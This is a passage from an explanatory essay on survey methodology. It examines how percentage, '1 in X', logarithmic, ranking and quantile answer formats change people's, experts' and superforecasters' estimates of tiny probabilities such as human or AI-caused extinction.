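| Human extinction from any cause | 5% (1 in 20) | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 2% (1 in 50) | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

People rated human extinction as 15,000 times as likely as one person's death by lightning when they answered in percentages, but 50 times less likely when they answered in "1 in X". Their estimates of AI's share of the extinction risk changed little. The median for AI was 40% of the median for all causes in percentages and 50% in "1 in X". People seem to have had a fairly steady sense of how much of the risk comes from AI, but almost no fixed idea of how large the total risk is.

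The answers for different dates also contradict each other. AI-caused extinction by 2100 can't be less likely than by 2030, because the longer period includes the shorter one. But the sample's median for 2030 was 0.001% (1 in 100,000) when people answered in percentages, and its median for 2100 was 300 times lower when they answered in "1 in X" form. If the same people answered both surveys, they can't have been reporting one settled belief both times.

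Nobody can check either set of answers against events, but we can calculate how small the true risk would have to be for the "1 in X" answers to be more accurate. Measured in orders of magnitude, 1 in 20 and 1 in 15 million are equally far from the truth if the true risk is about 1 in 17,000 (17,000 is roughly the square root of 20 × 15 million). The "1 in X" answer is closer only if the true risk is lower than that. For AI, the risk would have to be below about 1 in 39,000. Preferring the lower answers therefore means assuming that the risk is below these levels.

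Other surveys have produced figures similar to the 5%. *Public Opinion about Existential Risk* reports a survey of 395 Americans from MTurk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Their median estimates of the chance of human extinction were 1% within 50 years, 5% within 100 and 20% within 500. But surveys can agree because they share a bias, and their estimates for AI differ widely. When the research organisation Rethink Priorities surveyed Americans about extinction from AI by 2100, the median was around 15%, more than seven times FRI's figure, although the most common answer was only about 1%.

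### Separating the scale from the examples

FRI's second version introduced a new scale and a list of examples at the same time, so either could have caused the fall. People also saw this version second, after they had already thought about the question once, so some may simply have changed their minds.

A two-by-two experiment would separate these causes. Researchers would randomly assign each person to one of four versions, and nobody would answer twice. FRI's medians for extinction from any cause correspond to two of the four cells:

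| | No comparison events | Ten comparison events |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage | 5% | Missing |
| "1 in X" | Missing | 1 in 15 million |

Suppose, as an invented example, that people who answered in percentages after seeing the comparison events gave a median of 0.1%, and people who answered in "1 in X" without seeing the events gave a median of 1 in 10,000. The events alone would then have lowered the median by 1.7 orders of magnitude and the scale alone by 2.7, for a total of 4.4. The full drop from 5% to 1 in 15 million is 5.9 orders of magnitude. The remaining 1.5 would come from using the events and the scale together, perhaps because people find it easier to place their own "1 in X" next to a list of others.

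The examples should appear in the same form as the answers, so people who answer in percentages should read that death by lightning has a probability of 0.00033%. Otherwise the percentage group would have to convert between scales, and any difference between the groups might come from conversion mistakes. Two more groups could see only fairly common comparison events, such as throwing a six with a die, to test whether the effect depends on the examples being rare or just on having examples.

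The general public can supply enough participants for such a test, unlike the superforecasters. If 912 people took part and individual answers typically varied by three orders of magnitude, the study could estimate the average effects of the scale and of the examples to within about 0.4 orders each, and the extra effect of combining them to within about 0.8. That is precise enough to estimate how much each contributed to a fall of nearly six orders.

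The closest existing evidence comes from three experiments in *Experimental Tests of Risk Ladders in the Elicitation of Perceived Likelihood* (Persoskie and Downs, 2015). People estimated the likelihood of various hazards on different numerical scales, such as "1 in x" and "x in 100,000". Some also saw a set of comparison events or a risk ladder, which ranks known risks from rare to common. For unlikely hazards, the choice of scale strongly affected the size of the estimates, and seeing these comparisons didn't reduce the effect. The comparisons also didn't make people's numbers more consistent with their ratings on other kinds of scale.

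The comparisons did reduce gross overestimates of rare hazards, though they changed estimates of more common hazards less. The examples and the change of scale probably both contributed to the fall in FRI's survey, since examples tend to pull down very high answers and the scale matters even when everyone has seen the examples. But we can't tell from these experiments how much each contributed. We also can't compare a lower estimate of extinction with accident statistics, as we can for an everyday hazard.

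For that reason a designer should add some questions with known answers to all four versions. Karger suggests asking about causes of death such as lightning or a falling fridge, whose frequency researchers can look up. In September 2024 he said that his collaborator Pavel Atanasov was leading a large experiment of this kind. Early data from a few hundred people suggested that some ways of asking about low probabilities gave more accurate answers than others, though he didn't yet know whether that would hold up.

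### Why the public's answers move so much

One possible cause is the coarseness of percentages. Even people who don't round to multiples of 10 may have to answer on a slider that moves in whole percentage points, so they can't choose a value between 0 and 1%. Coarseness can also lower answers to zero, as it did in Tetlock and colleagues' long-range study.

But rounding can't explain FRI's result. Someone who believed the chance was 1 in 15 million and rounded to the nearest whole percentage would answer 0%, not 5%. The percentage version didn't force people to use large numbers either, since half of them gave 0.001% or less for AI-caused extinction by 2030.

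A better explanation is that people choose a number that sounds small on the scale in front of them. We mostly see percentages used for ordinary uncertainties, such as elections or rain, where 5% is very low, whereas we see "one in a million" used for lotteries. Karger describes an interview in which Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, was asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction. She said that she had to be an optimist and would lean towards a low risk, then suggested about 15% when pressed for a number. Someone who uses 15% to mean "unlikely" might well write 1 in 10,000 to mean the same thing on the other scale.

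Percentages also make it hard to interpret an answer of 50%. Some people mean that the event is as likely as not, but others mean that they have no idea, as in the everyday phrase "fifty-fifty". Suppose the event is rare, a fifth of respondents enter 50% because they don't know, and everyone else gives a small number. The "don't know" answers alone add 10 percentage points to the average. The median shifts less, but 62.5% of the people who gave a real estimate are now below it, instead of half.

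The survey behind *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* tried to prevent this by explaining that 50% means an event is equally likely to happen or not, and that 0% means it is certain never to happen. This should help, but the survey didn't compare people who read the explanation with people who didn't. A separate "don't know" button is a simpler precaution, though people with a vague opinion may also choose it to avoid the effort of giving a number. Researchers can then ask anyone who chooses it for a best guess and analyse those answers separately. The "1 in X" scale largely avoids the problem, because few people would write "1 in 2" to express ignorance.

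If the scale comes with a list of examples, people may anchor on the numbers they see. Karger's team tested this by removing the rarest examples from the list, and several people then chose the lowest number that remained. They may have had no idea how small that number was, or they may have meant "as unlikely as anything you've mentioned". In the second case, their answer expresses a real belief, but the number comes from the researcher's list.

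Examples can also teach people something. In the same interview, Karger asked Luisa Rodriguez for the chance that a person in the US dies from a bee or wasp sting. She guessed less than 1 in a million. He then told her that the figure for lightning was about 1 in 300,000. She reasoned that stings probably kill more people than lightning does, and raised her estimate to 1 in 70,000. The actual figure is around 1 in 50,000, so her error fell from more than a factor of 20 to a factor of about 1.4. Her new estimate was well above the example, so she was not just copying it. This is one person answering one question, and Karger said he didn't know whether comparison events help on average. The comparison helped her because she knew something about both lightning and wasps. Few people know as much about human extinction, so they have more reason to rely on the example number itself.

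### How well people handle very small ratios

In *What Very Small Numbers Mean*, Cohen, Ferrell and Johnson (2002) studied the scales using a visual task instead of questions about the future. They showed 80 psychology students a screen of 50,000 black and white dots for two seconds and asked what proportion were white. The true proportion was between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100. Some students answered with a decimal and the others in the form "1 in X". The researchers fitted a curve to each student's answers, and the averages of those curves imply the following typical answers.

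| True proportion | Answer as a decimal | Answer as "1 in X" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.09 (about 1 in 11) | 1 in 46 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.006 (about 1 in 160) | 1 in 190 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.0004 (about 1 in 2,400) | 1 in 810 |

On both scales, students greatly overestimated the proportion of white dots. The "1 in X" answers were lower than the decimal answers at the top of the range but higher at the bottom. When the true proportion rose a hundredfold, the "1 in X" answers rose only about 18-fold, while the decimals rose more than 200-fold. So "1 in X" doesn't always produce lower estimates, and it may make a rare event harder to distinguish from a very rare one.

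Answers on the different scales differed by a factor of about four at most, compared with 750,000 in FRI's survey. This suggests that changing the scale has a moderate effect on people's answers when they have something definite to look at. People asked about extinction have nothing comparable to look at. Their belief may be little more than "very unlikely", in which case the number they give would depend mostly on the scale and the examples.

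In another experiment, Cohen and colleagues asked 112 students to convert decimals into "1 in X" or the other way round. Only about 13% used real arithmetic, and some of those were still wrong by one or two orders of magnitude. About 63% reversed the order, so larger probabilities came out as smaller ones. They tended to copy the digits across, turning 0.0074 into "1 in 7,400" (it is about 1 in 135) or "1 in 200" into 0.02 (it is 0.005). The rest showed no consistent pattern or didn't do the task properly.

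These were university students, who are presumably closer to FRI's sample of graduates than to the public as a whole. If most of them can't convert between the scales, a survey shouldn't require anyone to do so. A respondent who gives a very different answer on a second scale may have made an arithmetic mistake rather than changed her mind. Software can catch some of these errors by converting her answer and showing it to her before she confirms it.

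There is only weak evidence that such problems mostly affect people with poor numeracy, at least when people are reading probabilities, so screening respondents or giving the less numerate ones a simpler scale may not solve them. In *"1-in-X" bias*, Sirota, Juanchich and Bonnefon (2018) tested 975 adults recruited on MTurk and found that those with lower numeracy or health literacy were no more prone to misjudge "1 in X" figures than the others. They measured numeracy with three questions about how good people thought they were with numbers, so an arithmetic test might have revealed a difference. Numeracy may also matter more when people have to produce a tiny probability themselves, and these results don't show that graduates and other respondents would react to a new answer scale in the same way.

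### Reading "1 in 200" and writing it

Sirota and his co-authors studied the 1-in-X effect, in which people who read a probability as "1 in X" find it larger than the same probability in other forms. This at first appears to contradict FRI's survey, where people who wrote their answers as "1 in X" gave far smaller probabilities.

Pighin, Savadori and colleagues first demonstrated the effect in *The 1-in-X Effect on the Subjective Assessment of Medical Probabilities*, with 63 patients on an Italian maternity ward. Each imagined a trip to Kenya. Half the versions of the questionnaire gave the risk of catching malaria as 1 in 200, and the others as the equivalent 5 in 1,000. On a scale from 1 (extremely low) to 7 (extremely high), the women who read "1 in 200" rated the probability at 3.8 on average, and those who read "5 in 1,000" rated it at 3.1. The "1 in 200" group was also more worried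 about the risk.

The effect seems to depend on the number 1. When Pighin and colleagues compared "3 in 48" with "10 in 160", people rated the two about equally. Asking people to imagine drawing a red ball from a jar did not change the effect, but a picture showing every person in the group as an icon removed it. Savadori and Pighin, in *Understanding the 1-in-X format effect in risk communication*, report ten further experiments that compared "1 in 50" with "20 in 1,000". People found "1 in 50" easier to picture and could more easily think of real situations it might describe. Greater empathy for the one person affected did not explain the effect.

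Sirota and his co-authors tested which format people misread, "1 in 13" or the equivalent "7 in 91". They asked some people to translate the risks onto numerical scales, where there is a right answer. People overestimated the risks more in the "1 in X" format, but the difference between formats was much clearer when people described the risk in words. When the four numerical scales were considered separately, the difference was statistically significant on only one.

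The bias that makes readers overestimate "1 in X" figures would make survey respondents write lower probabilities, because respondents start with an impression of the risk and look for a number to match, while readers do the reverse. If "1 in 200" feels too large for the risk a respondent has in mind, she will raise X, perhaps to 500, until the figure feels right.

Cohen and colleagues have some direct evidence for this. After the students had estimated proportions of dots, a second group did the reverse. They read a number and added white dots to a black screen until the proportion matched. On the average curves, students who read ".01" made about 1.1% of the dots white, and those who read "1 in 100" made about 1.7% white. Readers therefore took "1 in 100" to mean a larger proportion than ".01", while students estimating a true proportion of 1% had written a smaller number in "1 in X" than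 in decimals. The results of the two tasks weren't exact opposites, however, because people gave too high a proportion in both.

The 1-in-X effect can explain only a small part of the drop in FRI's survey. A difference of 0.7 on a seven-point scale might lead someone to double or triple X, but not to multiply it by hundreds of thousands. The effect matters more when researchers publish the results. Readers are likely to find "1 in 15 million" more alarming than "7 in 100 million", so the best form for collecting answers may not be the best for reporting them.

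### The main options

The table shows the same probabilities on several scales. The last column gives the position on a logarithmic scale, which represents how many times the probability has to be multiplied by ten to reach certainty.

| Probability as "1 in X" | Percentage | Number out of 100,000 | Position on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 5% | 5,000 | 1.3 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 100 | 3 |
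| 1 in 300,000 | 0.00033% | 0.33 | 5.5 |
| 1 in 15 million | 0.0000067% | 0.0067 | 7.2 |

Percentages that allow decimals are familiar and work equally well for likely events. They also let researchers compare new answers with those from earlier surveys, most of which used percentages. The instructions should include an example below 1%, because people can't tell from an empty box that decimals are allowed. The main danger is that people get the zeros wrong. Leaving out a zero after the decimal point makes an answer ten times too large, and typing 0.01 to mean 1% makes it a hundred times too small.

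A "1 in X" scale lets respondents express small probabilities without decimals. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023), which offers guidance on presenting numbers to the public, notes that frequencies may be more useful than percentages below 1%. But it also advises against comparing figures with different denominators, which respondents would have to do to keep several "1 in X" estimates consistent. A larger X means a smaller risk, which is easy to get backwards. The scale is also awkward for likely events, since 70% becomes 1 in 1.4. If researchers offer it for only one question, respondents may take it as a hint that the event is rare.

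A "1 in X" scale is also harder to understand for extinction. "1 in 300,000" is easy to understand for lightning because people can picture 300,000 people, one of whom will be killed. Human extinction happens to everybody or nobody, so respondents can't picture one person in a crowd and have to imagine something like 15 million possible futures instead.

With a fixed denominator, as in "how many chances out of 100,000?", larger numbers mean larger risks and answers are easy to compare. There is some evidence that this format also makes people more cautious. In *Effects of a relative-frequency elicitation question on likelihood judgment accuracy*, college students answered general-knowledge questions and then judged how likely they were to be right. Those asked how many out of 100 such questions they would get right gave lower and less scattered judgments than those asked for a probability,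 and less often claimed to be certain. But each question had two possible answers, so even a guess had a 50% chance of being right. The result may not carry over to events with a probability of 1 in 1,000.

The designer also has to choose the denominator, which limits the answers people can give. In whole numbers out of 100,000, the smallest possible risk above zero is 1 in 100,000, which is more than the lifetime risk of death by lightning. A denominator of 100 million lets people express the lightning risk, but a person who believes in a 5% risk has to write 5,000,000. The size of the denominator may also influence people's judgments directly. In *From group diffusion to ratio bias*, Price and Matthews (2009) found that people judged themselves less likely to suffer harm when a threat faced a larger group, even though they had been told the probability. A designer should therefore keep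 the same denominator throughout a survey, and should not expect answers out of 100 to match answers out of 100 million.

On a logarithmic scale, each step represents a factor of ten, so the range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 gets as much space as the range from 1 in 10 to 1 in 100. Respondents don't need to know what a logarithm is. *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* (Morris, 2023) set out FRI's plans for studying tiny probabilities. In reply, a reader named Stan Pinsent suggested that researchers first ask for the order of magnitude. Respondents would say whether their estimate lies between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100, between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, and so on, and then narrow it down. This avoids both strings of zeros and open-ended boxes.

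However, the ends of the scale may influence people's answers. The middle of a logarithmic scale that runs from certainty to 1 in 100 million is 1 in 10,000. If the scale stops at 1 in 10,000, the middle is 1 in 100. People who pick the middle because they don't know what to answer would therefore give probabilities a hundred times higher on the shorter scale, so the "fifty-fifty" problem would recur and be harder to spot. A designer who chooses this scale should test at least two lengths.

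The remaining option is to have people compare the event with known risks instead of giving a number. Morris describes FRI testing a method that gives people a comparison value, such as the risk of being struck by lightning, and asks whether their estimate is higher or lower. With seven comparison events spaced roughly a factor of ten apart, three such questions would place an answer in one of eight ranges. The first question would use the middle event, and each reply would rule out half of the remaining ranges.

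Ranking asks for the kind of judgment that was most stable in FRI's survey, where people changed their absolute estimates by a factor of more than half a million but kept roughly the same ratio between their estimates for extinction from AI and extinction as a whole. It also prevents conversion errors. But it yields only a range, and it depends even more on the choice of examples than the other methods do. People who want to say "very unlikely" will place the event below the rarest one on the list, whatever the probability of that rarest event. The list should therefore extend well beyond the range the designer expects, and half of the respondents should get a list with a different rarest event. If the median moves with the end of the list, the designer can conclude that people consider the event very unlikely but can't tell how unlikely they think it is.

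For most public surveys, percentages with decimals are the best choice for the main question, mainly because they allow comparison with other groups and earlier results. There isn't good evidence that they are the most accurate. A designer who needs to know whether a public estimate is stable enough to use in a cost-benefit calculation should give a random part of the sample a ranking question instead, and ask both groups about some everyday hazards with known rates. If the two methods give similar answers for extinction, that is some reassurance that the number isn't just a product of the scale. If they differ by a factor of 1,000, the errors on the everyday hazards will show which method worked better on familiar risks, but that method could still be the worse one for extinction.

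## Whether answer formats also change what experts and superforecasters say

The answer format affects what specialists say in at least some fields, including psychiatrists judging patients and AI researchers predicting technology. Nobody seems to have published a test of whether it also affects experts' or superforecasters' estimates of human extinction. Participants in FRI's 2022 tournament gave those estimates as percentages. The public put extinction at 5% when answering in that format, but at 1 in 15 million when answering in a "1 in X" format.

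### The dispute over the tournament's forecasts

By the end of the tournament, the median AI expert put the probability of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. When the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) announced the results, a critic asked in the comments whether the percentage scale alone had produced such high estimates. The FRI employee who replied guessed that the scale would affect experts less because they already had opinions, and superforecasters less because they were fluent with probability. The employee said the team had thought a lot about wording effects but had not spent much time on this one, and had been surprised by its size in the public survey.

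Even a weaker effect could be enormous, as the critic's example shows. Suppose the new format lowered the experts' answers by a factor of 10,000 and the superforecasters' by a factor of 1,000. The experts' 3% would become about 1 in 330,000, and the superforecasters' 0.38% about 1 in 260,000, both close to one person's lifetime risk of death by lightning. The eightfold gap between the groups would vanish, and the experts would be slightly less worried than the superforecasters. If the format affects one group more than the other, it could account for part of a disagreement that four months of debate did not resolve.

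Another commenter suspected that the list of rare events had influenced the public more than the "1 in X" scale had, and offered to bet on it. The critic expected a large drop even with very few examples. Neither had data from skilled forecasters.

The tournament's own forecasts don't show that the employee is right. The median superforecaster put AI-caused extinction by 2030 at 0.0001%, or 1 in a million, so superforecasters were clearly willing to type very small percentages. But the public's median for 2030 was also tiny, at 0.001%, and its answers for 2100 still fell sharply when the format changed. People who can write a very small percentage can still be influenced by the scale on questions where a very small number isn't their first thought.

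People who are good with numbers may be less affected by the answer format. When people mark a probability on a line from 0% to 100% instead of typing it, they choose 0%, 50% and 100% less often. The difference is largest among people with low numeracy, and superforecasters are presumably highly numerate. However, telling 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 1,000,000 is much harder than avoiding round numbers, so numeracy may help less with very small probabilities.

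The experts' existing opinions are a better reason to expect their answers to stay the same across formats, but they also make a test harder to interpret. People who discuss AI risk mostly use percentages, and about 42% of the tournament's experts said they had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. An expert who has told colleagues for years that the risk is 10% can convert this to "1 in 10" without thinking about the risk again. Her two answers will match because she remembers the number, even though a percentage scale may have influenced her original choice. The critic similarly argued that people in the effective altruism movement may arrive with a probability in mind while others won't. Researchers should therefore ask experts whether they have ever stated a probability for the event, and analyse those who haven't separately.

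In 2023 Morris described a planned FRI project to find out whether top forecasters, given good rewards for accuracy, could judge tiny probabilities without contradicting themselves. The project would also test their accuracy in simulated worlds, where researchers can work out the true probabilities. The results could affect policy. Some supporters of the precautionary principle, which calls for caution when a possible harm is severe and poorly understood, argue that if forecasters can't tell 0.001% from 0.000001%, governments should treat a 0.000001% risk as a 0.001% risk. That would multiply the calculated expected harm by a thousand.

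A year later, Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that his team had not yet repeated the public experiment with superforecasters or experts. He said that the tournament had asked about low probabilities in the standard way and that he would like to go back to its participants once he had better methods to test. No results of such a test seem to have appeared since. The Forecasting Research Institute's posts on the Effective Altruism Forum between July and November 2025 covered other work, such as LEAP and the biosecurity forecasts. For now, the best evidence comes from skilled people answering other kinds of questions.

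### Clinicians judging the risk of violence

In *Violence Risk Assessment and Risk Communication*, Slovic, Monahan and MacGregor (2000) gave summaries of real cases to forensic psychologists and psychiatrists, who judge how dangerous patients are as part of their job. Each summary described a patient hospitalized with a mental disorder, and the clinicians judged how likely the patient was to harm someone within six months of discharge. Clinicians whose response scale had more choices among the small probabilities gave lower estimates than those whose scale had fewer.

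For example, suppose one scale goes up in steps of 10% and another also offers 1%, 2% and 5%. A clinician who considers a patient fairly safe might choose the second-lowest option on either scale. That would be 10% on the first scale and 1% on the second, a tenfold difference even though her opinion of the patient is the same.

Slovic and colleagues asked some clinicians for frequencies, such as how many out of 100 similar patients would harm someone, and taught some how to make judgments of this kind. Neither approach removed the effect of the scale. A short lesson may not be enough to make experts immune to it, though a longer course might work better.

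The clinicians gave lower estimates on frequency scales than on probability scales. But when they also rated patients as low, medium or high risk, they saw the same likelihood as riskier if they had given it on a frequency scale. Slovic and colleagues found that the format of other people's estimates had a similar effect. The clinicians judged a patient to be much riskier when they read "2 out of 10" than when they read "20%", probably because frequencies bring more frightening images to mind. Similarly, members of the public tend to give smaller probabilities in the "1 in X" format but find probabilities more alarming when they read them in that format.

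The format can also affect what clinicians do. According to *Communicating Violence Risk*, they were more likely to keep a patient in hospital after reading that 20 out of 100 such patients would be violent than after reading that violence was "20% likely". A government adviser acting on an expert panel's estimate could easily react to the format in the same way.

This is good evidence that professional experience doesn't remove the influence of a scale, but it is weaker evidence about catastrophe experts. The clinicians knew a lot about violence but had never seen these patients, so they had to come up with a number on the spot, whereas an AI specialist may have thought about extinction for years. The clinicians were more like experts answering a new question, such as LEAP's on an AI-caused event that kills 50 people or does $100 billion of damage, for which few experts would have had a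 figure ready. Violence by discharged patients is also far more common than extinction presumably is. An estimate that starts at 10% or 20% might fall by half, or even by a factor of ten, but this research doesn't show whether experts' answers would fall by a factor of 10,000.

### How the number of categories affects the answer

Many forecasting questions list possible outcomes and ask for the probability of each. Craig Fox and Robert Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, found that people tend to spread probability too evenly over whatever categories they are given, a bias called partition dependence. Fox and Clemen think people start by giving every category an equal share, then adjust too little to fit what they believe.

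Even a slight tendency of this kind can greatly distort the estimate of a rare event. As a simple model, suppose a person's answer is a weighted average of the equal share and her real belief. With n categories and a weight w on the equal share:

stated probability = w × (1/n) + (1 − w) × believed probability

The table shows the result if w is only 5%.

| Number of categories | Answer from someone who believes 20% | Answer from someone who believes 0.1% |
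|---|---|---|
| 2 | 21.5% | 2.6% |
| 5 | 20.0% | 1.1% |
| 20 | 19.3% | 0.35% |

Someone who believes the risk is 20% gives almost the same answer however many categories there are, but someone who believes it is 0.1% gives an answer 26 times too high with two categories and 3.5 times too high with 20. A forecaster could therefore look excellent on ordinary questions and still make large errors on rare events, even though she forms her answers the same way for both.

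Fox and Clemen's five studies give each side of the dispute some support. The bias was weaker among people who knew more about the subject, as the FRI employee would expect. But it also appeared among leading decision analysts, whose work includes helping others state probabilities. They are probably the closest group in this literature to superforecasters, because both are comfortable with probability, although nobody had selected the analysts for accurate forecasts. That comfort didn't eliminate the bias among the analysts, so it may not eliminate it among superforecasters either.

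A question that asks only whether a catastrophe will happen has two categories, so an equal split starts each at 50%. If the question instead asks for the number of deaths and offers several ranges, the starting probabilities depend on how the ranges are drawn. With one range below a million deaths and four at or above it, equal shares put 80% on at least a million deaths, but with four ranges below and one at or above, they put only 20% there. Anyone comparing experts with the public should therefore give both groups the same ranges, and show some of each group a second set to measure how far the answers shift.

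### Asking AI researchers for a year or a probability

In the survey behind *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, AI researchers' answers tended to imply later dates when they were asked for the probability of a technology by a fixed year than when they were asked for the year it would reach a fixed probability. For instance, one group might answer 2050 when asked by what year a technology has a 50% chance of arriving, while a similar group asked for the probability by 2050 might answer only 30%.

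Small changes in the description of the technology can matter even more. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047. For a similar question about when machines could do the same for every occupation, the 50% date was 2116. These dates are 69 years apart but should be about the same, because occupations are made up of tasks, and machines that could do every task better and more cheaply could also take over every occupation. Researchers might give much earlier dates for both questions today, but that wouldn't explain the gap in 2023.

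These results count against the idea that knowing a subject is enough to keep forecasts steady. But researchers can publish papers on AI without having thought carefully about when it will reach a given level of ability. Many of them may have been considering the question for the first time, like the clinicians who read about an unfamiliar patient. Comparing researchers who had made such forecasts before with those who hadn't would test the employee's explanation more directly than comparing researchers with the public.

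The fixed-probability version might suit rare events, because respondents don't have to write small numbers. They could be asked for the year by which the total risk of a catastrophe reaches 1%. If the risk is constant, an answer of 100 years from now implies an annual risk of about 1 in 10,000. Some respondents might think the total risk will never reach 1%, so the question should offer that answer. The 1% could still act as a hint, so a designer should check whether people give consistent dates when the question uses 0.1% instead.

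### What rounding shows about fine distinctions

For superforecasters, the closest evidence comes from a test of how much information their numerical probabilities contain. Many analysts prefer words to numbers because they doubt that anyone can judge world politics precisely enough for the numbers to mean much, but words can be misread. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put its chance of success at about 30%, but wrote to President Kennedy that the plan had "a fair chance", which he took to mean that the odds were good.

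In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) tested how making forecasts coarser affects their accuracy, using 888,328 forecasts by 1,832 people in the Good Judgment Project. They divided the range from 0% to 100% into bins that match the ways analysts describe uncertainty: two for phrases such as "we judge", three for levels of confidence, and seven for the standard list of probability words. Whole percentages give 101 bins. The researchers replaced the original forecasts with coarser ones and scored both versions against what happened.

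For example, if forecasts are rounded to the middle of one of seven equal bins, each about 14 percentage points wide, a forecast of 3% becomes about 7%. If the event doesn't happen, the squared error rises from 0.0009 to 0.005. If it does happen, the rounded forecast scores slightly better. Over many questions, rounding makes scores worse if the forecaster had good reasons to say 3% instead of 7%. If the difference was just noise, rounding does little harm, and it can help people who give probabilities that are too extreme.

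Friedman and colleagues found that the coarser versions were consistently less accurate. The loss didn't depend on extreme forecasts, short time horizons or a particular scoring rule, and forecasters' finer distinctions were useful even without unusual education or numeracy. But the best forecasters seem to lose the most accuracy. In *Superforecasting* (2015), Tetlock and Dan Gardner describe a similar analysis by Mellers, in which rounding to the nearest 5% made superforecasters' answers less accurate. Regular forecasters lost little accuracy even when she rounded their answers to the nearest 20%.

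So superforecasters can make good use of a finer scale than most people need, and a designer shouldn't give them one with only a few options. But we can't tell from the test whether they would give the same answer on two different scales, because all the forecasts were percentages. A person could use percentages skilfully and still give much lower probabilities when asked for "1 in X".

We can also learn little from the results about probabilities as small as 1 in 100,000. The tournament's smallest step was one percentage point, so forecasters couldn't choose anything between 0% and 1%. They made a huge number of forecasts, but on only 380 questions. If every question had been about an independent event with a probability of 1 in 100,000, there would be a 99.6% chance that none of the events happened. With a probability of 1 in 1,000, that chance would still be 68%, so the outcomes couldn't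 have shown which forecasters could tell the two probabilities apart.

The tournament also gave people almost no reason to learn such distinctions. If an event's true probability is 1 in 100,000, a forecaster who says 1% worsens her expected Brier score on that question by only about 0.0001. The gap between the Brier scores of superforecasters' and regular forecasters' combined forecasts in the project was 0.049, nearly 500 times as large. People became superforecasters through their accuracy on much more uncertain events, and their skill may or may not carry over to very unlikely ones.

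Another version of the rounding test could cover small probabilities. Researchers would ask superforecasters and others to estimate the rates of many unusual causes of death without looking them up. They would then round each estimate to the nearest power of ten and check whether rounding moved it further from the official rate, measured in orders of magnitude. If rounding increased the typical error, the forecasters must have been making real distinctions within each factor of ten. If it didn't, asking them to choose between 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 50,000 would probably add little.

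### Probabilities and quantiles

Zhu and colleagues tested a different change of format in their online experiment. In the probability format, the survey divided a quantity's possible values into five ranges, and people assigned a probability to each. One question was about the exchange rate between the dollar and the rouble on 31 May 2024, with ranges such as 80 to 85 roubles. For the same question in the quantile format, people named a rate that they thought the actual rate had a 5% chance of being at or below, then did the same for 25%, 50%, 75% and 95%.

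The quantile format was much better for identifying good forecasters. One measure of this is Cronbach's alpha, which is higher when people who do well on some questions in a set also do well on the others. A value near 0 means the questions have little in common as a test of skill, and the maximum is 1.

| Measure of reliability | Probability format | Quantile format |
|---|---|---|
| Cronbach's alpha for sets of six questions | 0.06 to 0.56 | 0.54 to 0.76 |
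| Correlation between a person's accuracy in the first and fifth surveys | 0.26 | 0.58 |
| Share of the variation in later or earlier accuracy explained by the three surveys in between | 17% | 66% |

Zhu and colleagues also used simulated forecasters, whose true skill was known, to look for the cause. When the outcome was close to what everyone expected, probability scores bunched together, so good and bad forecasters were hard to tell apart. When the outcome was a surprise, only poor forecasters could get a perfect score, by putting extreme probabilities on the right range by luck. The quantile format identified skilled forecasters with fewer questions.

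This doesn't establish that quantile answers are closer to the truth, because the experiment used a different scoring rule for each format and mainly compared how reliably the scores separated one person from another. Its results are therefore most useful for finding new superforecasters cheaply. The quantile format also confused some people. The five values should increase from the 5% answer to the 95% answer, but some respondents gave them in reverse order, and others gave values that rose and then fell, as if drawing a bell curve.

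Experts and superforecasters might make fewer of these mistakes, which would give the quantile format a larger advantage with them than with the public. Or they might already do well enough in the probability format to gain little from switching. Nobody has repeated the experiment with either group, so a designer shouldn't assume that the result applies to them.

The experiment doesn't cover rare events either, because its most extreme quantiles were 5% and 95%. For a catastrophe, researchers could ask for the number of deaths from AI that has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being exceeded. But anyone confused by a 95% quantile will probably find a 99.9% quantile harder still. If a superforecaster answered ten million, researchers could later ask her for the probability of more than ten million deaths and see whether she said 1 in 1,000. That would test her consistency across the formats even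 though the true risk is unknown.

### What researchers have tested in each group

A direct test of the dispute would need fairly few participants, because the effect that worries the critic is so large. Suppose 60 superforecasters took part, half answering in percentages and half in "1 in X" after seeing the comparison events. If individual answers typically varied by three orders of magnitude, the study could estimate the format's effect on the average answer to within about 1.5 orders, which would be enough to detect a fall of three. With the 339 experts on the LEAP panel, the margin would be about 0.6 orders. Researchers would have to decide beforehand how to treat answers of zero, which have no logarithm.

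Everyday hazards would be a poor test of superforecasters' accuracy, because superforecasters with plenty of time would look up the risk of death by lightning. Simulated worlds, such as an unfamiliar game whose probabilities a computer can calculate, would be a better test. Until someone runs such a test, a study designer who needs experts to estimate the probability of a catastrophe should ask for percentages with decimals, so that the answers can be compared with the tournament's, and ask again later in the study using the "1 in X" format. If an expert's two answers differ by a factor of 100, the designer should show her both, ask which is closer to what she believes, and publish the original answers alongside the revised one.

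In the table, "untested" means that there seems to be no published test in that group.

| Change of format | General public | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| From percentages to "1 in X" with comparison events | Median for extinction fell by a factor of 750,000 | Untested | Untested |
| Other changes to the numerical scale | Large effect on estimates of rare hazards | Clinicians gave lower estimates when the scale had more small options | Untested |
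| Fixed year or fixed probability | One survey used both, but their accuracy is unknown | AI researchers' fixed-year answers implied later dates | Untested |
| Different numbers of categories | Answers drift towards equal shares, less so when people know the subject | Specialists in decision analysis also affected, but untested for catastrophes | Untested |
| Rounding to coarser steps | Untested in ordinary survey samples; volunteer forecasters lost some accuracy | Untested | Lost accuracy even when rounded to the nearest 5% |
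| From probabilities to quantiles | More reliable measure of skill, but more confusion | Untested | Untested |

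## Preparing each group before it answers

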